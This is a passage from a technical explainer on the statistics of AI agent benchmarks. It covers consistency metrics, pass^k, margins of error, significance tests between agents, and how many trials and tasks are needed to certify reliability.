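Because the formula treats successes and failures alike, 2 successes in 10 trials also score 0.36. An agent that fails every trial of every task scores 1, the same as an agent that never fails. The last column of the table shows what an evaluator would get on average from five runs per task.

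| Agent | Success rate | pass^8 | Retention at k = 8 | True outcome consistency | Average score from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| p = 0.8 on every task | 80% | 17% | 21% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| p = 0.5 on every task | 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| p = 0.2 on every task | 20% | 0.0003% | 0.001% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
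| Always fails | 0% | 0% | undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores from five runs are too high because a handful of runs often agree by luck. The excess averages 4p(1 − p)/n, where p is the chance of success and n is the number of runs, so it halves when the number of runs doubles. An evaluator can remove the excess by counting the pairs of runs that agree. If 4 of 5 runs succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree, so the corrected score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 instead of 0.36. A single task can get a negative score this way, but the average over many tasks is unbiased.

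An earlier version of the score had a worse problem, because it gave every task 0 unless all its runs agreed. The formula on Princeton's *Methodology* page in March 2026 was one minus the ratio of the runs' sample variance to p̂(1 − p̂). For pass-or-fail results, the sample variance is always p̂(1 − p̂) × n/(n − 1), so the ratio was n/(n − 1) whenever the runs disagreed. The result was then negative, and the software rounded it up to zero. The score for a whole benchmark was therefore just the share of tasks on which every run agreed. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public site for the results. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to a task with 4 successes in 5 runs and 0.04 to a task with 3. Scores from the preprint are not comparable with those in the final paper.

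### What the Princeton tests found

With the corrected score, Rabanser and colleagues still found only modest consistency across their 15 models. They tested the models on the airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 tasks of GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and working with files. They set the temperature to zero where possible. On the tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability, a broader average that includes outcome consistency, improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

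Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more from run to run. Another possible explanation is that weaker models fail more tasks on every run, and the formula scores those tasks as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded in only 16.7% of its runs, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15. If it had succeeded 16.7% of the time on every task, it would have scored about 0.56, so it must fail many of the same tasks on every run. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that was right about half the time.

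The same property may explain a surprising result on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues expected results to vary most from run to run on tasks of medium difficulty, but for most models, consistency rose or fell steadily from easy tasks to hard ones. The formula would give this pattern if a model's success rates stayed on one side of 50%, because harder tasks would then move the rate either towards 50% or further away from it.

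Rabanser and colleagues argue that, between two agents with equal accuracy, the one that always fails the same tasks is safer to deploy, because developers can find those tasks and put guardrails around them. The Thinkingbox figures for Astra support this, but the argument depends on someone noticing the failures. An agent that sends every refund of a certain kind to the wrong card has an outcome consistency of 1 on that task and a pass^k of zero for every k, and it harms every customer who asks for such a refund. For an agent bound by a policy, outcome consistency is useful for diagnosis only alongside the success or violation rate.

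Runs that agree on the outcome can also differ in the steps the agent took. Rabanser and colleagues compare the tool calls in different runs of the same task, first by how often each kind of action occurs and then by the order of the actions. All 15 agents on the tracker scored higher on the mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than on their order (0.58 to 0.78). Order matters for rules such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account, because an agent can break them by making the right calls in the wrong order.

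## Uncertainty in benchmark scores and in comparisons between agents

The scores in these studies are averages over a limited set of tasks: 26 airline tasks in Princeton's tests, 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and 507 tasks in Thinkingbox. The uncertainty of such an average depends on what the evaluator wants to learn from it.

The *fixed-benchmark* question is how well the agent does on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. A company might ask this if its benchmark consists of the 50 requests that make up nearly all of its customer contacts. Uncertainty then comes only from the limited number of trials, and the company can make it as small as it likes by running more.

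Most readers of a benchmark instead want to know how the agent would do on other tasks like these, which is the *population* question. Even if the evaluator knew the true p for all 50 tasks, another 50 tasks would give a different average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this is an assumption. Benchmark developers usually write or select their tasks deliberately, and extra trials cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

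### Between-task and within-task variance

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks at random and runs n trials on each. Task i has success probability pᵢ, and the agent succeeds in cᵢ of its n trials. Let μ be the average success probability over the whole population of tasks. The observed rate on task i then differs from μ for two reasons:

cᵢ/n − μ = (pᵢ − μ) + (cᵢ/n − pᵢ).

The difference pᵢ − μ reflects how hard the task is for this agent, and cᵢ/n − pᵢ is luck in the trials. Luck averages zero on every task, easy or hard, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add, as they did for user scripts and reruns. Let B be the variance of p between tasks, and let W be the average of p(1 − p) over tasks. The observed rate on one randomly drawn task has variance B + W/n. The benchmark score averages M such rates, so

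variance of the score = B/M + W/(Mn).

Running more trials per task reduces only the within-task part of the variance, W/(Mn). Adding tasks reduces both the within-task and between-task parts. When the question is about performance on a fixed benchmark, the tasks are not random, so the between-task part drops out, leaving only W/(Mn).

Miller works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table uses these values for a benchmark of 20 tasks.

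| Trials per task | Standard error, these 20 tasks | Standard error, other tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 11.2 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 2.0 points | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 0.9 points | 6.5 points |

Increasing the number of trials per task from 20 to 100 halves the error in the estimate for these 20 tasks but barely changes the error in the estimate for similar tasks. The error for similar tasks can't fall below 6.5 points unless the evaluator adds tasks.

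Lowering the agent's temperature does not remove this limit. Miller considers true-or-false questions where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at normal temperature. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The noise between runs disappears, with W falling from 1/6 to 0, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which triples the smallest variance that repeated trials can achieve.

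### Treating every trial as a separate task

A common mistake is to pool all the trials and calculate the standard error as if each came from a different task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated the effect by drawing 20 success probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and generating 20 trials for each, which gave an average success rate of 48.25%. The standard error was 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points, when they accounted for which task each trial came from, and 0.025 when they treated all 400 trials as independent.

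The 95% interval for the population of tasks is therefore about 34% to 63%. Pooling the trials gives 43% to 53%, which is too narrow for the population and too wide for the fixed benchmark, where within-task variation alone gives a standard error of 2.0 points. The pooled interval also keeps shrinking as trials accumulate on the same 20 tasks.

To estimate the standard error for the population of tasks, the evaluator computes the success rate on each task and divides the standard deviation of those M rates by √M. This already accounts for randomness in the trials, which increases the spread of the observed rates. For the fixed benchmark, the evaluator averages r(1 − r)/(n − 1) over the tasks, where r is the observed success rate on a task and n is the number of trials per task, then divides by M and takes the square root.

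Results on different tasks can also be correlated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he grouped the questions by passage. Customer-service tasks could be grouped by policy rule in the same way. If 20 tasks all depend on one refund rule, an agent that misreads the rule may fail all of them, so together they provide little more evidence than one task. The evaluator can calculate a success rate for each rule and estimate the standard error from the spread between those rates.

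### The margin of error on pass^k

The same split applies to pass^k, with p^k in place of p. If the evaluator ran exactly k trials per task, each task contributes 0 or 1 to the score. For a population pass^k of q, the standard error is then

√(q(1 − q)/M).

In 2024, gpt-4o achieved a pass^8 of about 25% on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. A score of 25% on that many tasks has a 95% margin of error of ±8 points. With 50 tasks, as in τ-bench's airline domain, the margin for the same score is ±12 points. Both margins assume that the tasks are a random sample.

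For the fixed benchmark the margin is smaller, but eight trials per task are too few to determine how much smaller. The within-task variance of a pass^8 result is p^8 − p^16, and no formula gives an unbiased estimate of p^16 from fewer than 16 trials. The fixed-benchmark margin is about ±5 points if p follows the Beta distribution fitted earlier to gpt-4o's retail results. It is about ±1 point under the other fitted curve, in which gpt-4o always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and about half the time on the rest, because eight successes in a row are very rare on the harder tasks.

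Unlimited trials would narrow the population margin only from ±8 points to about ±6 under the Beta distribution, and hardly at all if there are two groups of tasks.

### What a bootstrap resamples

Many evaluators get their error bars from a *bootstrap*. The computer draws a new data set at random from the original results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times, and evaluators use the spread of the recalculated scores to estimate uncertainty. The kind of uncertainty they estimate depends on what the computer draws, such as whole tasks or individual trials.

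To answer the population question, the computer has to draw whole tasks. With Thinkingbox's data, it would draw 507 tasks with replacement and keep all 20 results for each. Some tasks would appear more than once and others not at all, which imitates writing a different set of tasks. The method also works for pass^k, because each task has its own estimate.

Sun and Hansen (2026) instead resampled runs in *BC-Bench*, a benchmark of 101 programming tasks from Microsoft's business software. They ran each agent through the full set five times and bootstrapped the five overall scores. They state that the interval reflects variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in the Claude Code program, solved 68.5% of bug-fixing tasks, with an interval of 65.7% to 71.3%.

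The margin would be much wider than ±2.8 points for other tasks of the same kind. The agent succeeded in all five runs on half the tasks, and that share and its average score imply a margin between ±6 and ±9 points. Someone choosing an agent for their own code needs the wider margin.

Five values are also very few to resample. An ordinary bootstrap of five roughly normal scores gives a nominal 95% interval that covers the true mean only about 85% of the time, because the bootstrap underestimates the spread with so few values. The within-task part of the uncertainty can instead be estimated from each task's results, which provide far more data.

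Published error bars often don't make clear what kind of uncertainty they represent. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* quotes Anthropic's label for some recent results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and objects that it doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. A bar of one standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time. Resampling within problems keeps the set of problems the same, so these bars describe uncertainty in the score on that fixed benchmark.

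Resampling within problems also biases bootstrap scores for pass^k upward. The bootstrap draws trials with replacement, as the plug-in formula in effect does, so its scores centre on the plug-in estimate. For GPT-5.2 on Thinkingbox, they would centre on 11.75%, and the 95% interval would start no lower than about 10.2%, which is above the unbiased estimate of 8.7% from the same data.

### Small benchmarks

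The margins so far add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior contained it close to 95% of the time at every size.

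Miller recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most tests. Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller about benchmarks with thousands of questions and object to the approximation only when there are fewer than a few hundred. Most benchmarks for policy-bound agents are that small.

The normal interval is less accurate when pass^k scores are low, just as it was when a single task's success rate was near 100%. If an agent passes every trial on 2 of 50 tasks, the normal interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, and the Wilson interval from 1.1% to 13.5%. The Wilson interval applies only when each task contributes 0 or 1, as here, and not a fraction such as 8/10.

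For success rates averaged over a few dozen tasks, it partly helps to replace 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution (2.09 for 20 tasks). Bowyer and colleagues simulated results that came in groups, as repeated trials do, and found that in small samples even intervals that allowed for the grouping did not contain the true value at the stated rate. They favour Bayesian models for such data because these can describe both the differences between groups and the random variation within them.

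### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

An evaluator who compares two agents normally runs both on the same tasks. Tasks that are hard for one agent are often hard for the other, so the two scores share some error, which cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. A *paired analysis* takes advantage of this by calculating the difference between the agents on each task and treating the M differences as the data.

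In Miller's notation, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 2 × Cov(x_A, x_B)/M, where x_A and x_B are the two agents' true success probabilities on a task. If both agents' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the trials add no noise, pairing cuts the variance by a third. Miller calls this improvement "free" because it needs no extra runs.

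Pairing helps only when comparing agents over the wider population of tasks. On a fixed benchmark, the only uncertainty comes from random variation between trials, which is independent for the two agents, so the variance of the difference is the sum of their within-task variance components.

Milletarì and Kundu mix two kinds of standard error in their comparison of a model before and after further training on Thinkingbox. The scores in each of the five business domains have standard errors of 3.0 to 4.2 points, which include variation between tasks. The gaps between the two versions have standard errors of only 0.8 to 1.2 points. All five of these smaller errors can be reproduced from the published scores by counting only chance variation between trials, so they apply to these 507 tasks and understate the uncertainty for other tasks. The improvement is still clear, because the success rate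 rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

Their results also depend on the metric. The gain in single-trial success was clear, but the two versions' pass@5 and pass@20 did not differ significantly. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

Sun and Hansen used a paired *sign-flip test*. They calculated the difference between two agents' success counts on each task. If the agents were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the test considers every way of flipping the signs. The p-value is the share of those arrangements that produce a total difference at least as large as the observed one. In GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 65.1% to 59.8% (p = 0.026). The gap of 3.4 points between Claude Code and GitHub Copilot,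 both running Opus 4.6, had a p-value of 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold. That does not show that the two programs are equally good, because a test on 101 tasks can easily miss a difference of that size.

### McNemar and Wilcoxon tests

For pass^k with n = k, each agent either passes every trial of a task or doesn't. *McNemar's test* uses only the tasks on which the two agents differ. If b is the number of tasks that only the new agent passes every time, and c here is the number that only the old agent passes every time, the test statistic is

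(b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Tasks on which the agents agree drop out, however many there are.

The test probably would not find a significant difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra at the top of the Thinkingbox ranking. In the counts from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 trials on ten more tasks than GPT-6 Astra. The statistic is therefore 100 divided by the number of tasks on which only one of the two models passed every trial, and it exceeds 3.84 only if that number is 26 or fewer. The models would then have to agree on at least 481 of the 507 tasks, which seems unlikely because they come from different companies and each had mixed results on well over 100 tasks.

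When a task counts as passed only if every trial succeeds, McNemar's test ignores an improvement from no successes to two out of three. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* uses the success counts. It drops the tasks with no change, ranks the rest by the size of the change, and adds up the ranks of the tasks that improved. If the agents were equally good, that sum would be about half the total of all the ranks.

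*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to agents that operate a desktop computer, using OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in ordinary software. One strong agent, built on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%. The researchers then changed one condition at a time and compared the agents before and after each change, mostly with three runs per task.

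One experiment used task instructions rewritten to make the success criteria explicit. The two tests gave different answers for two of the three models.

| Model | Net change in tasks passed every time | McNemar | Average change in successes per task | Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +48 | Significant | +0.327 | Significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +22 | Significant | +0.089 | Not significant |
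| Kimi 2.5 | +9 | Not significant | +0.141 | Significant |

Claude improved mostly by passing more tasks in all three trials, while its total number of successes changed little. Kimi succeeded more often but rarely passed a task all three times. McNemar's result is more relevant to a company that needs every conversation to comply, while a developer looking for early signs of progress would learn more from Wilcoxon's.

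Removing randomness from the agents' output had no consistent effect on pass^3. At temperature 0, with the server set up so that other requests could not affect the output, a small Qwen model's pass^3 fell from 22.2% to 16.6%, while two other small models improved, OpenCUA from 12.5% to 18.0% and UI-TARS from 15.2% to 20.5%. All three changes were significant on both tests. Cosmetic changes to the desktop significantly reduced Claude's consistency, and the number of tasks it passed every time fell by 20. They had no significant effect on GPT-5 or Kimi.

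Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that ambiguous instructions are one cause of unreliability. That is plausible, but they used the grading scripts to help write the clearer instructions. Some of the gain in reliability may therefore come from telling the agent what the grader checks, which no customer could do.

An evaluator who runs many tests will find some significant results by luck. The study's main tables contain 24 comparisons with two tests each, so two or three of the 48 results would reach the 5% level even if none of the changes had any effect. Since 32 did, chance could explain a few of the weaker results but not most of them.

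### How far to trust a ranking

The problem of multiple comparisons is larger on leaderboards, which rank dozens of agents. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* analysed the public results for 26 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks with at least five trials each. It resampled whole tasks and adjusted for the number of comparisons. The analysis found no clear difference between the agents in 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and in 23% of all 325 possible pairs. The post calls these pairs statistically equivalent, but failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and a larger benchmark might find one.

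The agents were fairly consistent from trial to trial. Differences between tasks accounted for 50% to 80% of the variance in results, so the uncertainty came mainly from having only 89 tasks. In the post's analysis, treating all 52,104 trials as independent made the confidence intervals half as wide as they should have been.

Scores on that leaderboard fell from 67% at rank 5 to 62% at rank 13. Suppose that the agents at those two ranks each ran five trials per task, that differences between tasks account for 60% of the variance, and that the agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. The difference between their scores then has a margin of about ±4 points on these 89 tasks and about ±9 points for other tasks like them. The higher-ranked agent would probably be better on this benchmark, but it might not be better on a company's own work.

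The same limit applies to rankings that become stable after many trials. Hariri and colleagues ran 80 trials per question to get a stable order of models, but that order applies only to the mathematics questions they used. Milletarì and Kundu note that no model leads in all five of Thinkingbox's domains, so an overall ranking depends on how many tasks each domain contributes.

The scaffold, meaning the program around the model, can affect scores as much as the model does. Claude Opus 4.5's scores on Terminal-Bench spanned 15 points across four scaffolds, three times the gap between ranks 5 and 13. In Sun and Hansen's four paired comparisons, however, changing the model made a significant difference and changing the scaffold did not. They compared only two scaffolds, both mature commercial products, while the Terminal-Bench entries varied more widely.

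## How many trials and tasks an estimate needs

The number of trials an evaluator needs depends on what they want to show. It takes about 300 trials with no violations to show that an agent breaks a particular rule less than 1% of the time. Estimating an average success rate takes only a few trials per task but many tasks. Showing that one agent is slightly better than another can take thousands of trials of each.

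### Certifying one task or rule

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its agent breaks a refund rule in fewer than 1% of the conversations where the rule applies. The equation behind the rule of three, (1 − f)^n = 0.05, gives the minimum number of clean trials it needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f).

For f = 1% the right-hand side is 298.1, so the company needs 299 trials without a violation. For f = 0.1% it needs 2,995. The rule of three gives nearly the same answers, 300 and 3,000.

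If one violation turns up, the company has to count both ways of getting a record at least that good, no violations or exactly one:

(1 − f)^n + n × f × (1 − f)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that satisfies this for f = 1% is 473. Each further violation adds roughly another 150 trials.

| Violations observed | Trials needed to show f is below 1% | Trials needed to show f is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
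| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

A good agent can fail such a test by bad luck. An agent that breaks the rule once in 1,000 conversations has a 74% chance of getting through 299 trials without a violation, and one that breaks it once in 200 has a 22% chance. If the company plans from the start for 473 trials and allows one violation, the first agent's chance of passing rises to 92%.

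Only trials that test the rule count towards these totals. If the refund rule comes up in one task out of five, getting 299 relevant trials takes about 1,500 conversations.

Published tests of individual tasks are much smaller. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran agents on a set of office-administration tasks, 8 or 16 times each, and counted the runs that damaged records. For a task with no damage in 8 runs, the 95% interval for the damage rate reaches 36.9%, and for one with no damage in 16 runs, it reaches 20.6%. On one task, updating product prices, the agent did no damage in 8 runs but also never completed the task.

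Khurdi's calculations are available as a free software library, *evalpower*. After 16 runs with no failures, it calculates an upper limit of 17.1% on the failure rate, because it uses a one-sided 95% bound. The library also calculates how many runs an evaluator needs to see a failure. If an agent fails a task a quarter of the time, the evaluator needs 11 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

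The 299 trials also have to cover enough different tasks if the claim is about the rule in general. Suppose an agent always breaks the rule on 5% of tasks and never on the others. If the company runs ten tasks 30 times each, there is a 60% chance that the agent follows the rule on all ten, and the company then sees 300 trials without a violation even though the agent's violation rate is 5%.

### More tasks or more trials

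For an average over a population of tasks, the variance of the score is B/M + W/(Mn), where B is the variance between tasks and W the variance within them. With a fixed total of N = Mn trials, this becomes

(nB + W) / N,

which grows with n. The most precise design therefore runs every task once and uses as many tasks as possible. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, then 1,000 trials on 1,000 tasks give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The same 1,000 trials on 50 tasks give 4.3 points. If the company cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, the split makes no difference, and the standard error is 1.3 points either way.

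This ignores the work of making new tasks. Someone has to write the request, the database records and the correct outcome, then check that the task has only one right answer. For τ-bench's retail tasks, the checking alone took more than 40 trials per task.

Let a task cost C_task to write and a trial cost C_trial to run and grade. A benchmark then costs M × (C_task + n × C_trial). Multiplying this by the variance of the score and finding the n that makes the product smallest gives

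n = √[(W / B) × (C_task / C_trial)].

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, W/B is 2. If writing a task also costs as much as running 100 trials, the best n is √200, or about 14 trials per task. The table shows what a company could buy at those prices with a budget equal to the cost of 10,000 trials.

| Trials per task | Tasks the budget pays for | Standard error for other tasks like them |
|---|---|---|
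| 1 | 99 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 95 | 3.5 points |
| 14 | 87 | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 66 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 50 | 4.1 points |

Any number between 5 and 50 gives nearly the same precision, so an evaluator needs only a rough idea of the costs.

The best number of repeats depends as much on the ratio W/B as on the price of writing a task relative to running a trial, and W/B differs between agents. For a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, W/B equals a + b. The Beta curves fitted earlier to the Thinkingbox results imply a ratio of about 1.3 for Kimi-K3 and 0.18 for GPT-6 Astra, which nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task. If writing a task costs as much as running 100 trials, the best number of repeats is about 11 for Kimi-K3 and 4 for Astra.

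Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the ratio for 16 models, each of which attempted 99 programming problems five times under two prompts. On average, 80% of the problems came out the same way in all five runs. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the model that varied most. Based on these figures, five runs per problem is the best choice if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run.

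These models answered in a single message at a low temperature. A conversation with a simulated customer has more chances to vary between trials, so repeats are probably more useful for customer service agents. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate W and B, and then spending most of the money on new problems. The two variances can't be separated with only one run per problem.

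Estimating pass^k requires a higher minimum number of trials per task, because the unbiased formula needs n to be at least k. Pass^8 needs at least eight trials per task, even if two would be enough for the average success rate. Running a few more than k trials per task can be worth it, even if that means using fewer tasks. If p is 0.8 on every task, 1,000 trials give a standard error for pass^8 of 3.3 points with 125 tasks run eight times each, and 3.0 points with 100 tasks run ten times each. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two designs are almost equal, at 2.8 and 2.9 points.

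### The effective number of samples

The same facts can be put as a discount on repeated trials. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, borrow a correction from survey research, where interviewing five people in one household yields less information than interviewing five people in different households. They treat a task as the household and its trials as the members. If ρ is the correlation between two trials of the same task, n trials are worth

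n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones, each on a task of its own. This *effective number of samples* can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes. In the notation used here, ρ is B / (B + W). With p spread evenly between 0 and 1 it is 1/3, so 5 trials of a task are worth 2.1 independent trials, 20 are worth 2.7, and no number is worth more than 3.

Bay and Yearick applied this to records of two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model answering school and competition mathematics problems, with 10,000 answers per problem, and found values of ρ between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating the average score, 10,000 answers to one problem were therefore about as informative as one answer to each of two problems.

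Trials of the same task are correlated because they share that task's difficulty, not because one trial influences another. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the same problems, using a different model, the success rate on each problem varied little more than expected by chance, and the correlation left after allowing for difficulty was 0.0007. For a claim about one task, 299 trials still count as 299, and the formulas for pass^k still hold. The trials count for less only when they are used to draw conclusions about tasks outside the benchmark.

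With this correction, Thinkingbox's 10,140 trials per model are equivalent to about 1,100 independent trials for Kimi-K3 and about 590 for Astra, based on the fitted Beta curves. The Astra figure is not much larger than the number of tasks, 507.

Bay and Yearick advise running about 1/ρ trials per task, or two to three at the values of ρ they measured, and using the rest of the budget for more tasks. Their rule leaves out the cost of writing tasks, and the cost formula above often justifies several times as many trials per task.

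### Telling two agents apart

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a true difference. Evaluators usually plan for 80% power and a 5% significance level. A two-sided test at that level needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of experiments to reach that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 standard errors in all.

When two agents attempt the same M tasks n times each, the variance of the difference on one task is 2(1 − r)B + 2W/n, where r is the correlation between the agents' success probabilities. To detect a true difference d, the evaluator needs

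M = 7.85 × [2(1 − r)B + 2W/n] / d²

tasks, where 7.85 is 2.80 squared. The table shows the result for a difference of 5 percentage points, with r = 0.5 and p again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Trials per task | Tasks needed | Trials of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,309 | 1,309 |
| 5 | 471 | 2,355 |
| 20 | 314 | 6,280 |
| Unlimited | 262 | Unlimited |

A company that compares agents on 50 tasks cannot reliably detect a 5-point difference between them that would hold for other tasks. Even with unlimited trials of each task, the comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 11 points or more. If the company cares only about its own 50 tasks, 21 trials of each task by each agent are enough to detect a 5-point difference.

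Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a number of runs from a similar calculation. They take σ, the standard deviation of an agent's score from one run through the whole benchmark, and require

n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ / d)²

runs per agent. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. For 95% power instead of 80%, the 2-point figure rises to 15.

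Each run covers all 500 tasks, so 9 runs are 4,500 trials of each agent. On a benchmark of 50 similar tasks, σ would be about 4.7 points and the same formula would give 89 runs, again roughly 4,500 trials, so 9 runs would be far too few. The formula applies only to a fixed benchmark, because σ measures how much the score changes when the same tasks are run again. A 2-point gap that is clear on those 500 tasks may not hold for other software projects.

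*Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop work, estimates that detecting a 2-point difference between two versions of an agent takes 1,184 tasks at two runs each or 296 tasks at eight runs each. Both come to 2,368 runs per version. Tasks and repeats are interchangeable here only because the calculation assumes no true difference between the versions. If one version is better at some tasks and worse at others, repeats stop helping sooner.

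The study also saved runs by applying different rules for when an agent should stop to the same recorded runs, so the agent's random variation was identical under each rule. For one stopping rule, detecting a 2-point change then took 56 tasks with two runs each. A customer-service company could do the same to test any change that doesn't alter the conversation, such as a new filter that blocks refunds at the last step.

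On a single task, an evaluator needs about 197 trials of each agent to tell one with p = 0.8 from one with p = 0.9. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran several coding agents repeatedly on one programming task and measured the spread of their scores. It estimates that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling the agents apart takes between 39 and 113.

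### What evaluators do now

Three trials per task is the most common choice among those who repeat tasks. Nguyen and colleagues compared their own SEATauBench with seven other multilingual tests of agents. Five of the eight ran each task only once, and the other three, including SEATauBench, ran each task three times. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also had 13 models attempt each of 97 industrial data-analysis tasks three times. They used the repeated attempts to calculate the average score, pass@k and pass^k, but only the first attempt to measure how often an agent correctly stopped or continued.

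Sun and Hansen tried ten runs on an earlier version of BC-Bench with 55 tasks, then settled on five as a compromise between reliability and cost. Li and colleagues ran 20 trials per task and had to collect more than 180,000 conversations to test 18 models.

The table compares these designs with the calculations above. The last three columns are calculated. The two columns of differences use the same assumptions as the previous table, so they are a rough guide to each design and do not describe any particular pair of agents.

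| Benchmark | Tasks | Trials per task | Failure rate still possible after a perfect record on one task | Detectable difference, these tasks | Detectable difference, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEATauBench | 278 | 3 | 63% | 5.6 points | 7.4 points |
| DMAIC-Bench | 97 | 3 | 63% | 9.5 points | 12.5 points |
| BC-Bench | 101 | 5 | 45% | 7.2 points | 10.8 points |
| Thinkingbox | 507 | 20 | 14% | 1.6 points | 3.9 points |

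None of these benchmarks can certify that an agent is reliable on an individual task, and their developers do not claim that they can. Three trials per task are reasonable for estimating an average if there are several hundred tasks. For a benchmark of 100 tasks, writing new tasks would help more than adding a few more trials of each.

### Checking the results before the end

Evaluators can save trials by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the answer is clear. But they can't use the ordinary formulas at each check, because every extra check raises the chance of a misleading result. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only when the number of trials is fixed beforehand. If two agents are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the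 data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

The certification test has the same problem. Suppose a company runs 299 trials, sees one violation, and continues to 473 because the table allows one violation there. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% then has two chances to pass. It passes 5.0% of the time at 299 trials and another 2.6% at 473, so the company certifies it 7.6% of the time.

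One remedy is to choose in advance when to check the results and to make each check stricter. The company could certify the agent after 350 trials with no violations, or after 514 trials with exactly one. An agent with a 1% violation rate then passes just under 5% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes 91% of the time, about as often as under the fixed test of 473 trials, and needs fewer than 400 trials on average. Stopping early because the agent has already failed can't cause a false certification, so it needs no correction.

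When comparing agents, an evaluator can divide the 5% false-positive allowance equally among the looks, which means requiring a p-value below 1% at each of five looks. Methods from clinical trials use the allowance more fully. With five looks, Pocock's method requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors at each look, compared with 2.58 under equal division.

Other methods let the evaluator check the results after every trial. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that stay valid no matter when or why the evaluator stops. One way to build them is to treat the test as a bet. Suppose the company bets one unit against the hypothesis that the violation rate is 1% or more. It multiplies its stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after each clean trial and by 0.1 after each violation. If the rate is 1% or more, the bet at best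 breaks even on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore stop and certify the agent as soon as the stake reaches 20 units.

The stake reaches 20 after 332 trials with no violations, or after 587 trials with one violation. The company needs 33 more trials than the fixed test in the first case and 114 more in the second, but it can look at the results at any time.

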